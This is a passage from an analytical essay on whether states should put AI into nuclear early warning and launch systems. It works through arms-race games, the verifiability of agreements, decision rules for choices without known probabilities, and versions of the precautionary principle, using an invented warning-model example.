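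| Game | Loss to a state that deploys alone | Loss to the state that refrained | Loss to each if both deploy | What each state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5 | 40 | 30 | Deploys, whatever the other does |
| Copying | 15 | 40 | 30 | Does the same as the other |
| Restraint | 25 | 30 | 45 | Refrains, whatever the other does |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival refrains, a state can cut its loss from 10 to 5 by deploying. If its rival deploys, it can cut its loss from 40 to 30 by deploying too. Both states therefore deploy and lose 30 each, although they would have lost only 10 each if both had refrained.

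In the copying game, deploying alone raises a state's loss from 10 to 15, so neither state wants to go first. But if one deploys, the other cuts its loss from 40 to 30 by following. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes this kind of rush to acquire a technology that a rival has gained. Each state's choice depends on the probability *q* that it thinks its rival will deploy. It expects to lose 10 + 30*q* by refraining and 15 + 15*q* by deploying, so refraining is better only if *q* is below one third. A government could start the race by mistake if it overestimated the chance that its rival would deploy, and a public announcement that military AI is a race might encourage that mistake.

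In the restraint game, accidents do enough harm to outweigh any advantage from deploying. Deploying raises a state's loss from 10 to 25 if the rival refrains, and from 30 to 45 if the rival deploys. Neither state needs a treaty or trust in the other to refrain. The secretary's claim that delay is the greater risk holds in the race but not here.

Which game the states are playing depends on the size of the accident risk. In the race, suppose each state's own model also causes accidents that add *x* a year to that state's losses. If *x* is below 5, both still deploy. If it is between 5 and 10, each does what the other does, and if it is above 10, both refrain. Accidents caused by the rival's model do not affect the choice, because the state suffers them whether or not it deploys. A state that considers only its own losses will also ignore the harm its model could do to the rival, so it will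 deploy in some cases where both would be better off if neither did.

Nobody can measure *x* precisely enough to tell which game states are in. If a nuclear war counted as a loss of 10,000 units, the difference between deploying and copying would be 5 units, or an extra 1 in 2,000 chance of war each year. On this scale, Barrett and colleagues' main estimate of the risk from false alarms runs from 2 to 700 units a year, so a state could not detect a change of 5. Officials could therefore disagree about which game they were in even if they agreed on every other number.

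The two governments might also disagree about how much harm an accident would do. If one expected severe harm and refrained from deploying AI, while the other expected minor harm and deployed it, the cautious government would bear the larger loss. It would then have a selfish reason to share evidence of how warning models fail, since a rival that took accidents more seriously might refrain for its own sake. The rival might suspect exaggeration, so it would find the evidence more convincing if it could reproduce the failures on its own models.

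The loss of 40 also needs a separate justification for each use of AI. If a rival improved its early warning, the state's own leader would have just as much time as before. The state would be worse off if the rival's model raised false alarms or made the rival bolder, but deploying a similar model would not remove either danger. A rival that got better at detecting submarines could threaten the state's own nuclear forces. In the ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official responsible for arms control, says that even a 10 percent increase in the risk to American missile submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. McGuire doubts that such large vessels can stay hidden as sensors and AI improve. Yet the remedy would be better ways of hiding submarines, or other forces that could survive an attack. A faster warning model would help only if the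 state decided to launch on warning because it no longer trusted its submarines to survive.

Unlike the players in these games, real states can change their minds. In the copying game, a state that had a tested model ready but unused could follow a rival within weeks, and would bear the loss of 40 only until then. It could reasonably wait even if it thought the rival fairly likely to deploy.

### Whether states could check an agreement

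States in a race would all gain from an agreement to refrain if they could trust one another to keep it. Lin argues that such an agreement would be fundamentally unverifiable, so states should not rely on one. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI development happens indoors, and much of it is civilian. Inspectors inside a building could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code it was actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code. Vaddi also says that governments closely guard information about their military use of AI.

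Schwartz and Horowitz support a ban on automated launch even though they accept that checking compliance might be impossible. They argue that a country has more to lose by cheating once it has made a formal public commitment, particularly if it has also put the ban into its own law. Spies and intercepted messages might also reveal a violation.

In the race, a state gains 5 by deploying while its rival refrains, so the expected penalty for cheating has to exceed 5. If the chance of discovery were 1 in 4, the penalty itself would have to exceed 20. Sanctions and lost reputation might add up to a penalty that large for automated launch, which most governments would regard as outrageous. They would probably fall short for a fusion model, which a government could describe as a routine upgrade.

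Lin's argument is strongest in the race, where each state gains by cheating undetected. In the copying game, a state only needs to believe that its rival is more than two-thirds likely to refrain, and ordinary intelligence gathering may sometimes justify that much confidence. In the restraint game, a state has nothing to verify. Lin thinks states can reduce the dangers of their own AI through self-restraint, whatever their rivals do, and he does not conclude that they should deploy it.

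States could also agree to limit things that inspectors can count. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, which could reach their targets quickly. Lowther and McGiffin cite the treaty as a result of putting rivals under time pressure. A similar agreement today could give leaders more time than the fusion model would, and neither side would need to read the other's code.

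## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are missing

The state in the example can describe situations where the fusion model would help and others where it would do harm, but it cannot say how likely each is. Since the 1940s, economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for deciding without probabilities. These rules can give opposite answers to the same problem, so a government should know what a rule assumes before adopting it.

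### Three scenarios and two options

The table compares deploying the fusion model with refraining (keeping the present system). Each loss is an invented figure for the yearly chance of nuclear war, in chances per million. Exactly one of the scenarios will occur. In "familiar crises", real crises resemble the data on which the developers tested the model. In "unfamiliar crises", they do not, and the model makes confident mistakes. In "new missiles", a rival deploys weapons that overwhelm the present warning system but not the model.

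| Scenario | Loss from deploying | Loss from refraining | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar crises | 2 | 5 | Deploying, by 3 |
| Unfamiliar crises | 50 | 20 | Refraining, by 30 |
| New missiles | 5 | 45 | Deploying, by 40 |

No option is best in every scenario, so the state needs a rule for weighing the scenarios against each other.

The losses in the table are far below the median estimate by Barrett and colleagues, which is 0.9 percent a year, or 9,000 in a million. This doesn't affect the comparison, because multiplying all the losses by the same number doesn't change the answer that any rule below gives. But the table makes the problem look easier than it is, since a real state would be unsure of the losses as well as the scenarios' probabilities.

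### Expected loss with subjective probabilities

Officials could state their own probabilities for the scenarios, multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. Suppose one official gives familiar crises a probability of 80 percent and the other two scenarios 10 percent each. The expected loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1 from deploying and 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 45 = 10.5 from refraining, so this official would deploy.

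A second official assigns a probability of 30 percent to unfamiliar crises and 60 percent to familiar ones. The expected losses are then 16.7 from deploying and 13.5 from refraining, so this official would refrain. If both officials assign new missiles a probability of 10 percent, the better choice changes from deploying to refraining when the probability of unfamiliar crises passes about 20 percent.

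The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of this method in 1954. He started from the idea that people's bets reveal their probabilities, and proved that if a person's choices among bets satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if every event had a probability, even when there are no statistics about it. Ellsberg (1961) explains this argument in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* before criticising it.

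One of these axioms is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some scenario, that result should not affect the choice between them. The reasoning is that if someone would choose the first option knowing the scenario will not happen, and would not mind which option they had knowing it will, they have no reason to choose the second option before finding out.

On Savage's view, a government that refrains from using AI because the probabilities are unknowable is still acting as if unfamiliar crises were likely enough to outweigh the other two scenarios. It might as well state the probabilities it is assuming so that others can criticise them.

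Officials may, however, have no good basis for their figures. Ellsberg remarks that a person's best guess might change almost hourly with their mood. A defender of Savage can reply that stating guesses at least shows what officials disagree about. In the example, the two officials agree on every loss and on the probability of new missiles, so they can focus on whether the developers' tests resemble a real crisis.

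### Ellsberg's paradox

Ellsberg's own objection is that reasonable people may not want to follow Savage's axioms. He imagines an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of the following bets pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
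| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that people very often preferred bet I (on red) to bet II (on black), and bet IV (on black or yellow) to bet III (on red or yellow). No set of probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies that black is more likely than red. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both lose on yellow, and III and IV both win on it, so yellow should not affect the choice within either pair.

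Many of the people Ellsberg asked were decision theorists. Some changed their answers to fit the axioms, but others kept them after thinking it over, including, Ellsberg reports, Savage when last tested. Frank Knight had imagined a similar choice between urns forty years earlier. He thought someone who did not know the proportions would have to act as if the chances were equal, which is not what Ellsberg found.

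An advocate of Savage's axioms might object that these people count the worst possibilities twice, since their best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg replies that a best estimate can rest on very little evidence. Someone might trust it when betting pennies but, when the stakes are high, also want to know how much they could reasonably expect to lose if it is wrong. He claims only that nobody has shown this attitude to be irrational. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes such behaviour as ubiquitous, but its being common does not settle whether a government ought to behave the same way.

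Ellsberg says people will probably find it hard to judge probabilities in cases such as the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, which are central to much of nuclear warning. He also points out that a dislike of unknown odds tends to favour existing practice over innovation, and that people may be wrongly confident in existing practice because they have ignored some danger. In the table, the loss from refraining ranges from 5 to 45, almost as widely as the loss from deploying. A dislike of unknown odds is therefore only a weak reason to keep the old system, whose performance against new missiles is also unknown.

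### Maximin

Maximin uses no probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst loss is 50 if the state deploys and 45 if it refrains, so under maximin it refrains. If the table is right, its loss will then not exceed 45.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) criticised the philosopher John Rawls for relying on this rule in his theory of justice. Harsanyi argues that under maximin nobody should ever cross a street, because a car might hit them. He also imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires the New Yorker to take the dull job, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the other job is.

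The table can show the same problem. Suppose the state learned that familiar crises had a probability of 98 percent and each of the other scenarios had a probability of 1 percent. Its expected loss would be 2.51 from deploying and 5.55 from refraining. Under maximin it would still refrain, even though refraining more than doubled the expected risk of war.

Defenders of maximin can answer that people know flying is safe, whereas the state knows nothing comparable about its scenarios. This answer is partly convincing, but it limits maximin to cases where people know almost nothing about the probabilities. Some philosophers, including Stephen Gardiner, accept the rule only under specified conditions, which also matter in the debate over nuclear deterrence. Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes gives reasonable results, but only when its expected benefit is about the same as that of a calculation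 using probabilities.

His example also assumes that the New Yorker who stays at home has no chance of dying soon. If there were even a tiny chance of a fatal accident at home, both jobs would have the same worst outcome, and maximin would rank them equally. Similarly, if the state listed its possible outcomes as "war" and "no war", instead of giving a chance of war for each scenario, the worst outcome would be nuclear war whether or not it deployed AI.

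Maximin can also depend on risks that the decision does not affect. Suppose a rival's new missiles would add 10 to the risk of war whichever warning system the state used. The loss in that scenario would rise to 15 if the state deployed and 55 if it refrained. The worst loss would then be 50 for deploying and 55 for refraining, so the state would deploy.

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares rules like these by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom, which Ellsberg cites as a close relative of the sure-thing principle, excludes this kind of reversal. Under this axiom, adding the same amount to every option's result in one scenario must not change the choice.

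### Equal weighting

Without evidence about the probabilities, the state can also treat every scenario as equally likely. The average loss is then (2 + 50 + 5) / 3 = 19 from deploying and (5 + 20 + 45) / 3 = 23.3 from refraining, so the state deploys. This rule follows the principle of indifference, which holds that someone with no reason to think one scenario more likely than another should assign them equal probabilities.

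The answer depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. The analyst could split unfamiliar crises into two scenarios, one in which an enemy feeds false data to the sensors and one in which it uses weapons nobody has seen. If the losses are the same in both, the average loss is (2 + 50 + 50 + 5) / 4 = 26.75 from deploying and (5 + 20 + 20 + 45) / 4 = 22.5 from refraining. The state now refrains, although it has learned nothing new.

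A defender of equal weights could reserve them for possibilities that are alike, such as the faces of a die, but "crises resemble the test data" and "a rival deploys new missiles" are not alike in this way. Harsanyi's moral theory uses equal probabilities, and he says in a note to his article that they could instead express the moral principle that everyone's interests count equally. Scenarios have no interests, so the state cannot justify equal weights in that way. It could still use them as a rough check on other calculations.

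### Hurwicz's rule

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that compares them by a weighted average of their worst and best outcomes, with the decision-maker choosing the weights. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he meant it for cases with too little evidence to assign probabilities.

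Let *w* be the weight on the worst case. The score for deploying is 50*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 48*w*, and the score for refraining is 45*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 40*w*. These scores are losses, so lower is better. Deploying has the lower score when 8*w* < 3, or *w* < 0.375. A state that gave the two cases equal weight would get 26 for deploying and 25 for refraining, so it would refrain.

The rule does not specify which weight officials should use. A supporter could say that the weight makes the officials' degree of caution explicit, and that maximin fixes it at 1. But officials who disagreed about the weight could not settle the matter with evidence, as they might if they disagreed about a probability.

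The rule also leaves out everything between the best and worst cases. Suppose the fusion model handled new missiles badly, so that the loss from deploying in that scenario was 49 instead of 5. The best and worst losses from deploying would still be 2 and 50. A state with a weight of 0.3 would therefore still deploy, even though deploying was now worse in two of the three scenarios and only slightly better in the other.

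Hurwicz showed that rules of this kind follow from axioms that look harmless. Under one axiom, renaming the scenarios should not change how the options rank. Under another, merging two scenarios should not change the ranking if each option has the same loss in both. Suppose option A loses 2, 2 and 50 in three scenarios, and option B loses 50, 50 and 2. After the first two scenarios are merged, A loses 2 and 50 while B loses 50 and 2, so the options are equally good if names don't matter. Renaming B's original three scenarios turns its losses into 2, 50 and 50. Option A is therefore no better than an option that loses 2, 50 and 50, so the middle loss has no effect on the ranking.

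This is hard to accept, because A is never worse than that option and is much better in one scenario. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* points out that the axioms become inconsistent if we also require such an option to rank strictly higher. Equal weighting meets this requirement, but its answers change when an analyst merges scenarios. A calculation with probabilities can meet the requirement and give the same answer after merging, because a merged scenario gets the combined probability of its parts. But then the names of the scenarios matter, since some scenarios are more likely than others.

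### Minimax regret

An option's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss the state could have had in that scenario. Under the minimax regret rule, the state chooses the option whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest.

| Scenario | Regret from deploying | Regret from refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar crises | 2 − 2 = 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Unfamiliar crises | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
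| New missiles | 5 − 5 = 0 | 45 − 5 = 40 |
| Largest regret | 30 | 40 |

The state deploys, because its largest possible regret is then 30 instead of 40. The rule's advantage is that it depends only on the difference the decision makes. If new missiles added 10 to the risk of war under both options, the regrets would stay the same, so the choice would not reverse as it does under maximin.

Its main weakness is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that the state does not choose. Suppose an official suggests keeping the missiles at a level of readiness where launching them would take hours. A false alarm would then be much less dangerous, but a rival with new missiles might be tempted to attack first. The invented losses for this option are 4 in familiar crises, 5 in unfamiliar crises and 60 when the rival has new missiles.

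The smallest loss in unfamiliar crises is now 5 instead of 20, so the regret from deploying in that scenario rises from 30 to 45. The largest regret from refraining is still 40, and the largest regret from the new option is 60 − 5 = 55. Adding the new option therefore makes the state switch from deploying to refraining, even though it rejects that option. Ellsberg notes that choices based on regret respect the sure-thing principle but violate another of Savage's axioms, which requires a single consistent ranking of the options.

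A defender might say that responsibility depends on the available options, because an inquiry after a disaster would ask what else the government could have done. That is fair if the new option is realistic. The state would then have to agree on a full list of realistic options before calculating any regrets, and adding a trial of the model to the list could change the ranking again.

### Worst expected loss over a set of probabilities

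Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret ignore any evidence the state has about which scenarios are more likely. But the state has test results, drills and some intelligence about its rival's missiles, which may be enough to rule out some probabilities without identifying a single correct set.

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published axioms for a rule that suits this situation. The decision-maker lists every set of probabilities that seems reasonable, calculates each option's expected loss under each set, and chooses the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. If only one set is reasonable, this is Savage's method. If the decision-maker allows every possible set, the rule gives the same result as maximin.

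Suppose officials agree that the probability of unfamiliar crises is between 0.05 and 0.40, and that the probability of new missiles is between 0.05 and 0.30. Familiar crises have whatever probability remains. Both options do best in familiar crises, so their expected losses are highest when the other two scenarios are as likely as the limits allow. The probabilities are then 0.30 for familiar crises, 0.40 for unfamiliar crises and 0.30 for new missiles:

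- Deploying: 0.30 × 2 + 0.40 × 50 + 0.30 × 5 = 22.1
- Refraining: 0.30 × 5 + 0.40 × 20 + 0.30 × 45 = 23

The state deploys. If officials raise the upper limit for unfamiliar crises from 0.40 to 0.50, the worst case leaves a probability of only 0.20 for familiar crises:

- Deploying: 0.20 × 2 + 0.50 × 50 + 0.30 × 5 = 26.9
- Refraining: 0.20 × 5 + 0.50 × 20 + 0.30 × 45 = 24.5

Now it refrains. The answer changes when the limit passes about 0.43.

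This rule can explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's example. Bet I always has a 1/3 chance of winning, whereas bet II might have none. Bet IV always has a 2/3 chance, but bet III might have only 1/3. Someone who picks the bet with the better worst-case chance in each pair will choose I and IV.

The rule departs from Savage's theory because it favors hedging. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) describe two possible states of the world and a bet on each. A person who knows nothing about the probabilities may consider the bets equally good yet prefer half of each, because that guarantees half the prize. They think this person could reasonably deny that the preference is a mistake.

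They also distinguish choices that people can justify to others from choices that others cannot prove wrong. People can justify a choice to others only if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set. Neither option in the example meets this condition. If unfamiliar crises have a probability of 0.40 and new missiles 0.05, the expected loss is 21.35 from deploying and 13 from refraining. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.30, the losses are 5.3 and 17.75. The state still has to decide, and it can do so by comparing worst expected losses, but it should not claim that the evidence requires its choice.

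Critics of the rule find it too extreme to judge an option by its least favourable probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a decision-maker could use a smaller set of probabilities than the evidence allows. They trace the extremity to an axiom they call caution, which favours an option with a certain result unless an uncertain one is at least as good under every probability. The axiom gives no special status to refraining from using AI in nuclear command and control, because the result of refraining is also uncertain.

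Ellsberg had suggested a milder rule, which combines the expected loss under the best estimate with the worst expected loss. The more confidence people have in the best estimate, the more weight they give it. Ellsberg describes people who use this rule as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they think.

Suppose the state's best estimate is that the three scenarios are equally likely, and the upper limit for unfamiliar crises is 0.50. With a weight of 1/4 on the best estimate, the score for deploying is 0.25 × 19 + 0.75 × 26.9 = 24.9, and the score for refraining is 0.25 × 23.3 + 0.75 × 24.5 = 24.2. The state refrains because that score is lower. With a weight of 1/2, the scores are about 23.0 and 23.9, so it deploys. Given the same evidence, the choice therefore depends on how much officials trust the best estimate.

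### When the rules disagree

Officials should not settle a disagreement between the rules by counting how many favour each option, because the rules overlap too much. For example, equal weighting is one case of expected loss, and maximin is the most cautious version of both Hurwicz's rule and Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

It is more useful to ask how much the losses would have to change before each rule led to a different decision. The loss of 50 from deploying in unfamiliar crises is probably the hardest number in the table to estimate. The next table shows the value of that loss above which the state would refrain under each rule, with all the other numbers unchanged.

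| Rule | Choice when the loss is 50 | State refrains if the loss is above |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refrain | 45 |
| Worst expected loss, upper limit 0.50 | Refrain | 45.2 |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.5 on the worst case | Refrain | 48 |
| Worst expected loss, upper limit 0.40 | Deploy | 52.25 |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.25 on the worst case | Deploy | 54 |
| Minimax regret | Deploy | 60 |
| Equal weighting | Deploy | 63 |

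The rules in the table disagree only if the loss is between 45 and 63. Below that range the state would deploy under every rule, and above it the state would refrain under every rule. The range is far narrower than the uncertainty about the loss. The main estimate by Barrett and colleagues covers a 350-fold range, and it does not include AI. Officials who spend months debating which rule is correct might therefore miss the more important question of whether the loss is closer to 5 or to 500.

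The rules also suit different amounts of knowledge. Maximin makes most sense when the state knows almost nothing about the probabilities, and expected loss when officials trust a particular estimate. The state in the example is in between, so a set of probabilities probably represents its knowledge best. But the evidence will rarely show whether an upper limit should be 0.40 or 0.50, and in this case that difference determines the outcome.

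### How an analyst can steer the answer

An analyst can often get a desired result without saying anything false, most simply by leaving out a scenario. If the analyst omits unfamiliar crises, deploying is better in both remaining scenarios, and no decision rule is needed. If the analyst omits new missiles instead, the state would refrain under every rule in the last table. A contractor might omit unfamiliar crises in good faith, because nobody there had thought of them.

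Small changes to the losses can have the same effect. If an analyst lowers the loss from deploying in unfamiliar crises from 50 to 44, all these rules, including maximin, favor deployment. Few readers would notice the change, and nobody could prove that 50 was the better figure.

An analyst who uses a set of probabilities can choose its limits. If the upper limit for unfamiliar crises stays at 0.40 but the upper limit for new missiles falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the worst expected loss is 21.95 from deploying and 21 from refraining, so the state refrains. The lower limits do not affect the result in this example, so an analyst could offer to compromise on them to seem flexible.

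The state can make such steering harder by agreeing on the options, scenarios and rule before anyone calculates a result. It could also ask one team that supports the model and one that opposes it to write separate tables, and then compare them. If the opponents' table includes a scenario that is missing from the supporters', officials can ask why. The final advice should give both the answer and the values at which it changes. A leader told only that "the analysis favours deployment" would not know that raising one upper limit from 0.40 to 0.50 reverses that conclusion.

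## Applying a precautionary principle

The decision rules in the previous section treat the fusion model and the present warning system equally. Many people think a new technology that could cause a catastrophe should face a stricter test. They often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require governments to protect against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven or quantified it.

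The principle comes from environmental and health policy. Regulators disregarded the dangers of asbestos, for example, because nobody had proven that it caused lung disease. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that by the time such proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. In nuclear warning, unlike with asbestos, the existing practice that a new technology would replace could also end in catastrophe.

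### Harm, evidence and remedy

Each version of the principle specifies a harm, the evidence needed to take the harm seriously, and a remedy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three parts as adjustable, so versions can differ greatly in strength. The table compares three versions.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | States may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
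| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Harm to human health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| Gardiner (2006) | An outcome the decision-makers find unacceptable | The outcome is realistic, but its likelihood is unknown or extremely insecure | Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad |

The Rio version only rules out uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against a threat of serious damage. An official who suspects that the fusion model will make confident mistakes would not have to prove it before asking for safeguards. But a rival's new missiles are also a threat of serious damage, so supporters of the model could use the same wording to argue that uncertainty about those missiles is no reason to postpone the model.

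The Wingspread version, drawn up by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. In the example, it would put the burden of proof on the contractor and the officials who want the fusion model. A rule about the burden of proof is incomplete until someone sets the standard of proof, which determines how heavy the burden is. If the proponents had to meet Saltini and Pan's ceiling on accidental launches, no feasible amount of testing would be enough, and the present warning system would fail too. If they had to show in realistic drills that officers make fewer mistakes with the model than without it, a good model could pass.

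The Wingspread Statement also requires an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing, and an open, democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. A state could examine the alternatives to the fusion model, but it could hardly open its warning procedures to public debate, and many of the people at risk live in other countries.

### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner permits maximin only under conditions that he took from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

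1. Knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or at best extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

The minimum also has to be acceptable, or there would be little point in guaranteeing it. Gardiner gives the example of buying insurance, where people give up a little money to rule out a ruinous loss.

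Applied strictly, the conditions would never permit maximin in a choice about nuclear warning, because a nuclear war could happen whatever the state chose. The state can use them if it considers only wars that its choice could bring about, which is how the table applies them.

| Condition | Automated launch | Early-warning fusion | Predictive maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods unknown or insecure | Yes | Yes | No: repair records supply most of them |
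| Further gains matter little | Yes, if enough forces would survive a first strike | No: the gain is a lower risk of war | No: savings and readiness are the purpose |
| Only the rejected option is unacceptable | Yes, for the same kind of state | No: either choice could lead to war | No: crews usually just replace a part too early or too late |
| Outcomes realistic | Yes: radars and computers have reported attacks that were not happening | Yes, for both choices | Yes, but they are mostly minor |

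Automated launch best fits the conditions for applying a precautionary principle. Software with authority to launch might have started a war in 1960, when the early-warning radar at Thule registered echoes from the moon as a missile attack. A state whose submarines would survive a surprise attack and could still retaliate gives up very little by refusing to automate. Refusing could encourage the surprise attack that Lowther and McGiffin fear, but an enemy has little reason to attack a state that could retaliate.

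By contrast, a state that kept all its weapons in a few silos near a hostile neighbour might care a great deal about the gains from automation, in which case it would not meet the conditions for using maximin.

The fusion model fails the second and third conditions. In the previous section's invented table, maximin favoured not deploying the model, although deploying it would cut the yearly chance of war from 45 to 5 in a million if a rival had new missiles. No government would consider that gain unimportant, so by Gardiner's conditions the state should not have used maximin there.

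Steel objects that the conditions limit the principle to easy cases. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and removes a catastrophe, many other decision rules lead to the same choice, but that agreement doesn't help officials decide when the sacrifice is larger. The objection largely holds for automated launch, which a state with secure submarines could reject by weighing expected losses. The advantage of Gardiner's version is that officials can reach the answer without agreeing on any probabilities.

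*There is no core to precaution* criticises Gardiner on different grounds, arguing that no single decision rule can capture precaution and offering several practices from navigation as better examples. Nuclear warning has comparable practices, such as requiring two kinds of sensor and testing software in a separate building. Engineers and officers adopted them to deal with particular dangers, without having to derive them from a general principle.

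### Precaution in the debate over nuclear AI

Shanahan writes that there may be "no better case" for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. He does not define the principle, but his recommendations suggest a fairly mild version. He wants governments to study how AI affects everything that feeds into a nuclear decision, including ordinary intelligence software, and he accepts that the results could justify banning some uses. He writes that the goal is not to halt AI adoption, and he expects AI to be valuable at little risk in areas such as warhead design and weapon security.

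One of Shanahan's proposals, which would cost almost nothing, is to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. An officer who knew that a language model had summarised a report could at least ask for the original. Elsewhere he describes the standard of accuracy in nuclear operations as "absolute". No model could meet that standard if officials took it literally, and NORAD's computers did not meet it in 1979 or 1980.

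Saltini proposed a much stronger remedy, a moratorium on neural networks (the layered models behind deep learning) in critical NC3 systems. She made the proposal in an article for the European Leadership Network before a 2023 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ideally, all nine nuclear-armed states would join, and the five that the treaty recognises would begin the talks.

Her article opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2029. An American warning model, trained on synthetic data, has never been wrong about a test launch. It falsely reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles, the operator has no time to verify it, and the United States launches a counterattack. Afterwards nobody can establish why the model was wrong, though some blame an unusual combination of a submarine drill and the weather.

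Saltini's reasons are that neural networks are opaque, can be confidently wrong, are open to tampering and have few real examples to learn from. All four apply to the fusion model. They show that it could fail in ways that are hard to foresee, but not that it would fail more often than the officers and software it would assist.

The article is unclear about when the moratorium should end, because it gives two very different conditions. In one place Saltini would keep it until the technology is "fully explainable", and in another until states have robust criteria for using neural networks or the models have become substantially more interpretable and reliable. In a policy brief from February 2025, Saltini writes that no current technique makes a large model interpretable without some loss of performance. A state that waited for full explainability might therefore wait indefinitely, or have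 to accept a weaker model.

Her precedent is the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, which gave scientists time to develop simulations and non-nuclear experiments and made it easier for the United States to support a test-ban treaty. But other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away and could not detect a neural network in a warning centre, so a moratorium on neural networks would depend more on each state's belief that it was protecting itself.

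The 2025 brief puts more emphasis on thresholds and risk assessment. Saltini now thinks AI can help in narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight. If engineers could largely solve false outputs and cyberattack, she thinks even an opaque vision model might be beneficial in early warning, as long as other systems did the same job. She would still require that a failure of the AI never have catastrophic consequences. But nobody can prove that a system meets this requirement if one fault might defeat several of its safeguards. The numerical ceiling that she and Pan proposed in 2024 at least allows for a small remaining risk.

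### Whether precaution forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to the principle in *Precautions & nature* (2008), arguing that strong versions give no guidance because precautions create risks of their own. Applied to all the risks involved, a strong version forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration's.

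The fusion model illustrates his point. Suppose a rule forbids a state to do anything that might lead to nuclear war. Deploying the model might lead to war if officers trusted one of its false alarms, while not deploying it might lead to war through a false alarm that the model would have caught. A compromise, such as giving the model to only half the shifts, carries some of both dangers, so the rule forbids all three options.

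Steel finds several replies from the principle's defenders inadequate. Some defenders would ignore risks below a minimum level of evidence, but this doesn't help when the risks of acting and of refraining both exceed it. Others say that a precaution addresses only the danger at hand, so a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection can set aside the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and serious harm. An official who considered only the errors of AI would make the same mistake, because tired officers also make errors.

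A third reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that regulating is also a government act, so the government is responsible for any harm the regulation causes. The distinction is even less useful in nuclear warning. The state built the present system and keeps its missiles ready to fire, so a mistaken launch would be the state's own act whether or not AI was involved.

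Steel's solution relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides this into two tests:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the less costly is better.

The rule "if there is some evidence that a warning system could cause a mistaken launch, do not use it" prohibits the fusion model and so favours the present system. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are evidence that the present system could also cause a mistaken launch, so the rule prohibits that too. It therefore fails the consistency test and cannot justify refusing the model.

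A narrower rule, "do not let software launch nuclear weapons when no person can stop it", passes the consistency test because the precaution, keeping people in the chain, does not break it. The test can also exclude reckless precautions. For example, a rule against starting a nuclear war on doubtful evidence could not justify attacking first on an intelligence warning, because the attack would break the rule.

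The efficiency test is most useful for choosing between designs. Suppose officers might treat a satellite alarm and a radar alarm as independent when the same fusion model produced both. The state could remove the danger by refusing the model, or it could label each alarm with the data and software that produced it. Labelling would cost much less, and there is no obvious way it could start a war, so the efficiency test favours it as long as drills show that officers notice the labels.

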